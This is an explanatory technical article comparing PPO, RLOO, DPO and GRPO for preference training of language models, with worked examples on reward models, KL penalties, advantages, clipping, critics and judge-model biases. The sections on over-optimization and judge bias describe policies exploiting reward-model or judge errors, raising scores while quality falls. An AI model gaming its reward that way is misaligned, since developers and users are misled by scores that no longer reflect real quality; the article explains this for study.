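# PPO, REINFORCE leave-one-out and direct preference methods compared for aligning language and multimodal models

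## What are the three methods trying to achieve?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. PPO and RLOO are forms of reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts the final score from a partial response, while RLOO has no critic. DPO skips the scoring and fits the model directly to a fixed collection of comparisons. Developers use these methods late in training, once the model can write fluent text.

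Without further training, a pretrained model only continues text plausibly. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which is Llama 3.1 after further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

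Given a prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, so the policy here is the model being trained.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

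Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the policy to make those answers more probable. The loss on one example is

−log π(y|x)

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but excludes the prompt's tokens, so the policy learns to answer questions rather than predict them. According to Lambert, the early recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, used roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

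SFT shows the policy answers to imitate but no bad answers, and it can't easily make the policy better than the demonstrations. Demonstrations also typically cost more to obtain than comparisons (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*), because judging two answers is easier than writing a good one.

A comparison becomes a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests apologizing, giving a reason and proposing a new deadline. The rejected response suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

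In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a set of comparisons to test judge models. Their annotators read a prompt and two responses, checked facts where necessary, and picked A, B or a tie on each of five criteria, with a written reason for each choice. Each comparison took 12 minutes on average and cost roughly $5, at about $25 an hour. Even on overall quality, 13.8% of the verdicts were ties, and in about a tenth of the comparisons the annotator preferred different responses on different criteria. A chosen/rejected label doesn't record ties, differences between criteria or the annotator's reasons.

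Labellers can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert notes that shuffling them into the dataset as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses.

### From comparisons to a score

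To turn comparisons into something a policy can maximize, PPO and RLOO rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that only the gap between two scores affects which response wins:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each response's true score plus random noise and picks the response with the higher perceived score. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula holds exactly.

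A reward model supplies the scores. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing, over the preference pairs,

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The gradient of this loss pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(gap). Pairs that the reward model misranks therefore have a strong effect, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none. The model is usually trained for only one pass through the data because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

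For example, a reward model might score four sampled responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, at 2, 1, 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers A to C is σ(2), or about 0.88, and the probability that they prefer A to B is σ(1), or about 0.73. B and D have equal scores, so the probability of preferring either one is 0.5. The loss on the pair A and C is about 0.13 if the labeller chooses A and about 2.13 if they choose C.

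Adding 100 to all four scores would not change any of these probabilities, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. It can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A single score per response cannot represent cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, and it averages over labellers who want different things. Bradley–Terry is a convenient approximation of human preference, and DPO uses it too.

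### The objective and its penalty

The common goal is a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from where it started:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E runs over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy after SFT. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

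The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows quickly when the policy favours responses to which the reference model gave low probability. (Lambert calls this direction of the divergence "reverse" and Zeng and colleagues call it "forward", but the formula is the same.) The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model.

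*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) writes the same objective as the expected value of an adjusted reward, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Suppose training has made response A ten times as probable as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1, A's reward falls from 2 to about 1.77. With β = 1, it falls to about −0.3 because the penalty for moving away from the reference model is larger than the original reward.

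The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning readily exploits the model's errors. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because the policy's text loses coherence without it. Lambert lists symptoms such as repeated text, sudden changes of language, excessive special characters, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Milder cases, such as long, confident answers that score well but are unhelpful, are harder to spot.

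This is generally called over-optimization, where the training score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized the policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

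A larger β slows this process but doesn't stop it. According to Lambert, many developers now turn the penalty off in reasoning training, where the reward often comes from a unit test or a known answer. Such a check is presumably harder to exploit than a learned score, though a badly written test also has loopholes.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

PPO and RLOO improve the objective by gradient ascent, and the obstacle is that the reward arrives only after the policy has sampled a complete response. Ordinary backpropagation does not pass through that random choice. The policy-gradient identity gets round the problem. For one prompt, with ∇ as the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters:

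∇E[r(x, y)] = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π(y|x)

= Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)

= E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)]

The first line expresses the expectation as a sum over all possible responses. The second uses the chain rule, ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the third rewrites the sum as an average over the policy's own responses. The full sum is infeasible to compute, but we can estimate the gradient by sampling a few responses, scoring them, and averaging reward times the gradient of log-probability. This doesn't require the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from a reward model, a person or a unit test.

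This estimate is correct on average and noisy in practice. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. As long as b does not depend on the sampled response, it contributes nothing on average:

E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = b ∇Σ_y π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline b can be moved outside the sum only because it doesn't depend on y, though it may depend on the prompt or on other responses drawn separately. The KL penalty makes the adjusted reward depend on π, which adds the term −β E[∇log π(y|x)] to the gradient, but this term is zero for the same reason.

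Without a baseline, the four responses have weights of 2, 1, 0 and 1, so the update makes A, B and D more likely and C has no effect. With a baseline of 1, fixed beforehand, the weights become 1, 0, −1 and 0. The update then makes A more likely and C less likely, and the two average responses have no effect. Adding 100 to every score changes the raw weights to 102, 101, 100 and 101, so each update mostly reinforces whatever the policy happened to sample. A baseline of 101 restores the weights of 1, 0, −1 and 0. The difference between reward and baseline is the advantage. PPO takes its baseline from the critic, and RLOO takes it from the scores of the other responses to the same prompt.

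### Where the responses come from

PPO and RLOO are online methods, which means they generate and score new responses during training. DPO in its original form is offline, so it trains on a fixed set of responses made beforehand.

A response is on-policy if the current version of the policy produced it. The policy-gradient identity strictly requires such responses. Lambert reports that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. The batch is slightly out of date after the first step, and PPO's clipping limits the harm this causes. Offline data can also start out on-policy. If a developer samples pairs from the SFT model, has them labelled, and then runs DPO on them, the pairs match the policy at the first step but match it less well as training changes the policy.

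### How researchers measure success

Over-optimization inflates the reward model's score, so that score can't settle which method is best, and researchers mostly compare win rates instead. They let two models answer the same test prompts, ask a judge to pick the better answer each time, and report the share of prompts each model wins. The judge may be a person but is very often another language model, which is cheaper. Lambert reprints a widely used judging prompt from the chat test MT-Bench. It instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and to disregard the order and length of the answers.

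Judge models still show both biases. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve of them on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and compared their verdicts with human ones. With each pair shown in both orders, the judges picked the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2%. On average, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, although the figure was about 87% for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results, which *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends.

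Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for length bias. Judges in the PRIMEAPE experiment picked the longer response 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for humans. On overall quality, judges and humans differed by 0.2 points when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, but judges favoured the longer response by 9.1 points more than humans did when it was at least twice as long. Longer answers also tend to have different content, so these figures don't isolate verbosity as the cause. Still, length bias is probably the most concerning bias when comparing training methods, since a method that makes responses longer may win more often for that reason alone. Some benchmarks report length-controlled win rates, which use regression to estimate the result at equal length, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes the problem as persistent.

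Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues found this in nine of twelve combinations of judge and generator, with an excess of 5.2 to 11.0 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) points out that this bias needs careful measurement, because a judge's win rate for its own answers also reflects their real quality. A panel of judges offers limited protection. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with humans, and their majority vote scored slightly below the best single judge. The comparison with humans is also limited, since only one annotator labelled each pair. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports the same problems with order, length and self-preference in judges that read images.

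The biases can also enter training, because developers use judge models to label preference pairs or supply rewards. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a policy may then learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving. If the same judge also computes the win rate, exploiting its biases will look like improvement.

### What each method needs

PPO and RLOO use preference pairs only to build the reward model, so they need neither the pairs nor a reward model when a unit test or a known answer supplies the reward. DPO always needs the pairs. In their standard forms, all three methods also use a reference model.

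| Method | Preference pairs | Reward model | Critic | Fresh samples during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes, to train the reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO | Yes, to train the reward model | Yes | No | Yes, at least two per prompt |
| DPO | Yes, as the training data itself | No | No | No |

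## How does PPO train a language model?

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted the policy to learn more from each batch of experience. A standard policy-gradient method needs on-policy samples, so it takes one gradient step on a batch and discards it. Taking several steps on the same batch would save data, but they found that this often causes destructively large changes in the policy, which PPO limits.

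*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied PPO to language models, using a reward model trained on human choices and including a KL penalty in the reward. InstructGPT used the same method on a larger scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with PPO and some extra pretraining data, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

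In each PPO step, the policy generates a response to every prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the responses. PPO combines these scores with the critic's predictions to compute an advantage for every token. It then updates the policy and the critic with several gradient steps on the batch before the policy generates new responses.

### Each token is an action

The policy gradient in its simplest form treats a whole response as one choice with one reward. PPO treats each token as a separate choice. At position t, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a_t is the next token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient becomes

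∇J = E[Σ_t A_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

where A_t is the advantage of token t. If an answer starts well and then goes wrong, A_t can be positive for the early tokens and negative for the later ones. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem: deciding which of many actions caused a reward that came much later.

A language model normally gets one score at the end of its response, whereas a walking robot may get a reward at every step. Any difference in credit between the model's tokens therefore has to come from the KL penalty or the critic.

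### Rewards for every token

While the policy writes, the training program stores the probability it gave to each token. This version of the policy is π_old, because the policy will change during the gradient steps that follow. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. The reward for token t is then

r_t = −β [log π_old(a_t|s_t) − log π_ref(a_t|s_t)]

and the last token also receives the reward model's score r(x, y). For example, suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3. With β = 0.05, the token costs 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A token that the policy favours less than the reference model does earns a small bonus, although the costs outweigh the bonuses on average. Summed over the response, these rewards equal the reward model's score minus the usual KL penalty, but PPO charges the penalty at the tokens where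 the drift occurs.

The 2019 experiments either fixed β or adjusted it during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Most recent implementations fix it, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), whose own runs used 0.05. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a lower value of 0.0325 worked better, presumably because a better reward model is harder to exploit.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) point out in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that the reward model's score is valid only at the end of a response, because its training loss applies only at the end-of-text marker. A response that reaches the length limit without this marker has no defined score. They give such responses a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages the policy from writing overlong responses.

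### What the critic predicts

At each position, the critic predicts the total reward still to come, written V(s_t). It usually starts as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues initialized their critic this way, and *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that InstructGPT did too.

A copy of the reward model is a rough starting point for the critic. Huang and colleagues show a reward model's output at every position of one summary, which begins "Been with GF". The output is −4.87 after "Be", −4.47 after "Been" and −5.85 after "Been with", but the final score is 0.65. The early outputs are poor predictions of the final score, so the critic has to learn better ones during PPO.

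To measure how a single token changed the outlook, PPO computes the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This is the reward for the token plus the critic's prediction after it, minus the prediction before it. Nothing remains to predict after the last token, so the next value is zero. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training almost always uses γ = 1 because, as Lambert explains, the score applies to the whole response and there is no good reason to value some positions less than others.

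Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these errors into the advantage estimate that PPO normally uses:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much the errors at later tokens count. One pass over the response, from the last token to the first, computes all the advantage estimates, because Â_t = δ_t + γλÂ_{t+1}.

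Suppose a three-token response receives a final reward of 2, with no discounting and no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.8 before the second and 1.5 before the third. The TD errors are then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| TD error | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
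| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 0.5 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, so each token's advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction before that token. At λ = 0, the advantage is only the immediate change in the critic's prediction.

### Why λ trades bias against noise

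With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so the gradient estimate is correct on average even if the critic is poor. But the first token's advantage depends on every token sampled after it. The same good opening might get an advantage of 1.5 in one response and −1 in another because the endings differed, and averaging out this noise takes many samples.

With λ = 0, the later tokens affect the first token's advantage only through the critic's prediction. This removes most of the noise, but any error in the prediction directly affects the gradient. Suppose the critic had predicted 0.2 instead of 0.8 after the first token. At λ = 0, the first token's advantage would change from 0.3 to −0.3, and training would discourage a token that led to a good answer. At λ = 1, the advantage would still be 1.5.

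Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise. More samples reduce noise, but even unlimited samples don't remove bias, and a biased gradient can lead training to a poor policy. Setting λ slightly below 1 reduces noise but adds a little bias, and 0.95 is a common default for language models.

Even with λ at 0.95, close to 1, PPO relies heavily on the critic for long answers. In a 53-token summary, the last TD error reaches the first token with a weight of 0.95⁵², or about 7%. In a 500-token answer, that weight is below one in a hundred billion, so the final score influences the early tokens almost entirely through the critic.

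### Several gradient steps on one batch

After the first gradient step, the policy differs from π_old, which wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

ρ_t = π(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t)

A ratio of 1.3 indicates that the token is now 30% more probable than when the policy wrote it. Maximizing the average of ρ_tÂ_t gives the ordinary policy gradient at the first step, where every ratio is 1, and reweights the tokens afterwards. By itself, though, this objective keeps rewarding larger and larger ratios for tokens with positive advantages. PPO instead maximizes

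L_clip = E[min(ρ_tÂ_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â_t)]

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

At a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +1, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so the gradient for this token is zero and PPO stops raising its probability, which is already more than 20% higher than before. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability. This reverses a rise in the wrong direction, which may have happened because updates for other tokens changed the same parameters.

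| Ratio | Advantage | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.2 | Zero |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | Lowers the token's probability |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | Raises the token's probability |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.8 | Zero |

A token's ratio can still leave the clipping range. Clipping stops the token's own gradient from pushing the ratio further past the limit, but gradients from other tokens can do so. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, an area around the old policy where updates are considered safe. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization, enforced a trust region with a hard limit on the KL divergence, which required more complicated calculations.

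The limits are also relative to each token's old probability. With an upper limit of 1.2 times that probability, PPO stops encouraging increases for a token that started at 0.01 once it passes 0.012. A token that started at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Rare tokens may include the reasoning steps that a model most needs to learn, and Lambert counts the tight limit on them among the weaknesses of clipping each token separately. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability and keeps the lower one at 0.8 times.

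The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With neither clipping nor a KL penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74. The policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, trained from scratch, so these results are weak evidence about pretrained language models.

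The KL penalty already limits drift from the reference model over the whole run, while the clip only limits movement away from π_old within one batch. Lambert argues that the clip matters much less for fine-tuning language models than for training agents from scratch. Many developers take only one gradient step per batch, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. DAPO, however, takes 16 steps per batch. Tülu 3 used four for its 8B and 70B models, but dropped to one for its 405B model to keep training stable.

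### Training the critic

The critic learns from the same batch by minimizing its squared prediction error:

L_V = E[(V(s_t) − R̂_t)²]

The target R̂_t is the advantage plus the critic's old prediction. In the three-token example at λ = 1, all three targets equal the final reward of 2. The squared errors are 2.25, 1.44 and 0.25, with a mean of about 1.31. At λ = 0, the targets are 0.8, 1.5 and 2, so the critic partly learns from its own later predictions.

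Many implementations also clip changes to the critic's value estimates. With a range of 0.2, the first value in the example could rise from 0.5 to 0.7 before its gradient stopped for that batch. The program minimizes −L_clip + cL_V, where c sets the weight of the critic's loss. The original PPO could also include a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

### What PPO asks of its users

Standard PPO runs four models together. The policy and the critic change during training, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lists the need to coordinate these models, along with PPO's sensitivity to its settings, among the reasons PPO is hard to scale up.

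There are many settings to choose. Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2020 experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, using the Pythia family of open models at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their PPO runs used these values:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Responses sampled in total | 1,000,000 |
| Responses per batch | 512 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 4 |
| Learning rate at the start | 0.000003 |
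| Sampling temperature (randomness of the responses) | 0.7 |
| KL penalty β | 0.05 |
| Discount γ | 1 |
| λ | 0.95 |
| Policy clip ε | 0.2 |
| Critic clip range | 0.2 |
| Weight of the critic's loss | 0.1 |

Some choices that the formulas leave out also matter, and Huang and colleagues list more than 20 across the whole pipeline. One is to switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives a token different probabilities on two passes. The ratios then differ from 1 before any update, and the KL penalties become unreliable.

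Padding tokens are filler that makes all texts in a batch the same length. Developers often use the end-of-text marker as padding. Because supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, the model then never learns to produce the marker, and it often keeps writing after the summary should have ended. In PPO, those responses would get the −1 reward. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate padding token. They also standardize the advantages in each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

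With these choices, GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1B runs failed, though they differed from the other 1B runs only in random seed. Their KL divergence from the starting model reached about 50 and 85, and their total reward was higher even after the penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to run words together without spaces.

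Zheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse with plain PPO on a 7B model. The training loss converged and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses better. The warning signs were longer responses, growing KL divergence and falling perplexity (which indicates that the policy had become more certain of each next token). Of the constraints they tried, only penalties on the KL divergence or on the policy's entropy (the spread of its choices) kept training stable for long.

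## How does RLOO work, and can the critic be dropped?

In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy writes k responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average score of the other k − 1. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) used this baseline in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* to train a model on the Travelling Salesman Problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) credits the estimator to both Salimans and Knowles (2014) and Kool and colleagues. Ahmadian and colleagues applied RLOO to preference training of language models in 2024 and argued that PPO's critic is unnecessary there.

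### The leave-one-out baseline

For responses y_1, …, y_k to a prompt x, let R_i be the reward model's score for response i minus the KL penalty for the whole response. RLOO estimates the gradient as

ĝ = (1/k) Σ_i (R_i − b_i) ∇log π(y_i|x), where b_i = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

A baseline keeps the gradient correct on average if it doesn't depend on the response it applies to. The policy samples the k responses independently, and b_i leaves out R_i, so b_i meets this condition. For a fixed prompt, the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages:

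E[b_i ∇log π(y_i|x)] = E[b_i] · E[∇log π(y_i|x)] = E[b_i] · 0 = 0

The ordinary group mean R̄ includes R_i, so this argument doesn't cover it. The damage is small, however. The other rewards sum to kR̄ − R_i, and therefore

R_i − b_i = R_i − (kR̄ − R_i)/(k − 1) = (k/(k − 1)) (R_i − R̄)

Subtracting the group mean thus gives the RLOO gradient multiplied by (k − 1)/k. With four responses, the resulting gradient is a quarter smaller than the RLOO gradient but still points in the right direction on average, and a higher learning rate compensates for the smaller size.

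For the four responses with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 1, ignoring the KL penalty, the calculation is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the other three | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| RLOO advantage | 4/3 | 0 | −4/3 | 0 |
| Score minus group mean | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The advantages don't change if all four scores rise by the same amount, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, the running average of all rewards so far in training, but with it a shift in all four scores does change the advantages. If a prompt is hard and all its responses score below the running average, the update makes all of them less likely, including the best one.

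Because the leave-one-out baseline is an estimate from k − 1 samples, each advantage has k/(k − 1) times the variance it would have if the baseline were the true expected reward. That doubles the variance at k = 2, and adds a third at k = 4 and about 3% at k = 32. Ahmadian and colleagues used k = 2 and k = 4. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) used RLOO with 32 responses per prompt to train 3B and 8B models on mathematics.

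Their reward was 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of the 32 responses is correct and the rest are wrong but well formatted. The correct response gets an advantage of 90, and each wrong one gets about −2.9. If 31 are correct and one is wrong but well formatted, each correct response gets about 2.9 and the wrong one gets −90. The advantage is therefore large in magnitude for a surprising result and small for an expected one, as it would be with a good critic. If all 32 responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

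### The whole response as one action

PPO treats each token as an action, while Ahmadian and colleagues treat the complete response as a single action, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. Each token in response A gets an advantage of 4/3, whether it belongs to the best sentence or the worst.

The gradient is still correct on average. A token that has no effect on the score appears in both good and bad responses, so its upward and downward pushes cancel over many samples. With fewer samples, they add noise, and longer responses contain more such tokens. A critic can reduce this noise by giving tokens different advantages, but with λ below 1 its prediction errors bias the gradient. The case for dropping the critic depends on how much noise it removes compared with how much bias it adds.

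### What GRPO does differently

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, also samples several responses per prompt and has no critic. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the four-response example, the population standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages become 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0.

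GRPO's division by the standard deviation only rescales the update within one prompt, but it also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. Suppose the responses to a second prompt score 1.1, 1, 0.9 and 1. The RLOO advantages are about 0.13, 0, −0.13 and 0, a tenth of those for the first prompt. The GRPO advantages are 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, the same as for the first prompt. The division helps if the reward model's scale varies between prompts for no good reason, and hurts if a gap of 0.1 is just noise in the reward model.

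With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts than RLOO does. For example, the sum of absolute advantages for a prompt with one correct response in eight is 44% of the sum for a prompt with four correct in eight under RLOO, and 66% under GRPO. GRPO's standard deviation also depends on R_i, so the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies.

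The original GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *VAPO* that this makes the tokens of long responses count for less. A token in a 2,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 200-token answer, so a long, rambling mistake gets only a weak correction per token. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removes both divisions. Its advantage is the reward minus the group mean, which equals the RLOO advantage multiplied by (k − 1)/k.

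### Adding PPO's clip

To take several gradient steps on one batch, a developer can put the RLOO advantage A_i = R_i − b_i into PPO's clipped objective:

(1/k) Σ_i Σ_t min(ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

Here ρ_{i,t} is the probability ratio for token t of response i. The first step follows the RLOO gradient, and after that the clip works as it does in PPO.

A single ratio for the whole response would better match the view of the response as one action, but it is the product of all the token ratios. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes about 145 times more likely, far outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. It is therefore more practical to use a separate ratio for each token with a shared advantage, as GRPO also does.

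### The argument against the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a critic is not worthwhile for fine-tuning a language model. Using a critic adds some bias to reduce noise, which makes sense when gradients are very noisy, as they are for a robot policy that starts from random weights. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so large, destructive updates are less likely. Earlier studies found REINFORCE too noisy for text, but Ahmadian and colleagues say those studies started with random or weak models.

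They also point out that PPO's rewards before the last token carry no information about quality, because the reward model scores only finished responses. The transitions are also deterministic, because the next state is always the existing text plus the chosen token. They conclude that one can reduce the problem to choosing a whole response to the prompt in a single step, which reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit problem.

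The point about deterministic transitions is the weakest of these. Chess moves are also deterministic, but knowing who is winning halfway through a game is still useful. In text, the uncertainty comes from the tokens the policy hasn't sampled yet. A half-finished proof may be almost certain to succeed or already bound to fail, and a good critic would predict which.

The component tests are stronger evidence. Ahmadian and colleagues ran PPO on Llama-7B with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue data, setting λ to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell steadily as λ fell. At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, and lower values rely more on its predictions, so the result suggests that this added reliance hurt more than it helped.

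They then found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, across all their datasets and models, which means the policy changed slowly from one batch to the next. Turning off clipping for both the policy and the critic did not hurt performance. Removing the probability ratio as well, with λ = 1, left a plain token-level policy gradient, which performed slightly better, if anything.

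To test the one-action view, they compared that token-level version, which has a learned baseline, with REINFORCE on whole responses, which uses the running average as its baseline. The whole-response version earned higher test rewards, and its win rates were 0.3 to 3 points higher. RLOO did better still and beat PPO in every setting.

These results are all for short answers. The context was limited to 512 tokens, and on the HH data the Llama model trained with RLOO at k = 4 averaged about 61 tokens per answer. The PPO model averaged only 16.5, which suggests that something went wrong in the PPO run, possibly in the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues also say they didn't study over-optimization, so the higher rewards may not mean better answers.

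### Critics that predict badly

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and RLOO gives all of those tokens the same advantage. If the final answer is wrong, RLOO lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the mistake. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated how each step in a solution changed the model's chance of success on MATH, a set of competition problems. Most steps changed it little or not at all. In one example, a single step was decisive, and the model always finished correctly after it.

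PPO's critic is supposed to find such steps, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that it barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps, even after an extensive search for good PPO settings. This helps explain why methods without a critic had done so well, since the credit assignment they gave up hardly worked.

Their remedy uses the determinism that Ahmadian and colleagues cite, but for the opposite purpose. Because a state is only text, the training program can feed a partial solution back to the policy, sample several continuations and use their average reward to estimate its value. If 3 of 9 continuations sampled before a step succeed, and all 9 sampled after it succeed, the step's advantage is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The value estimate is unbiased and needs no critic, but it requires many extra samples.

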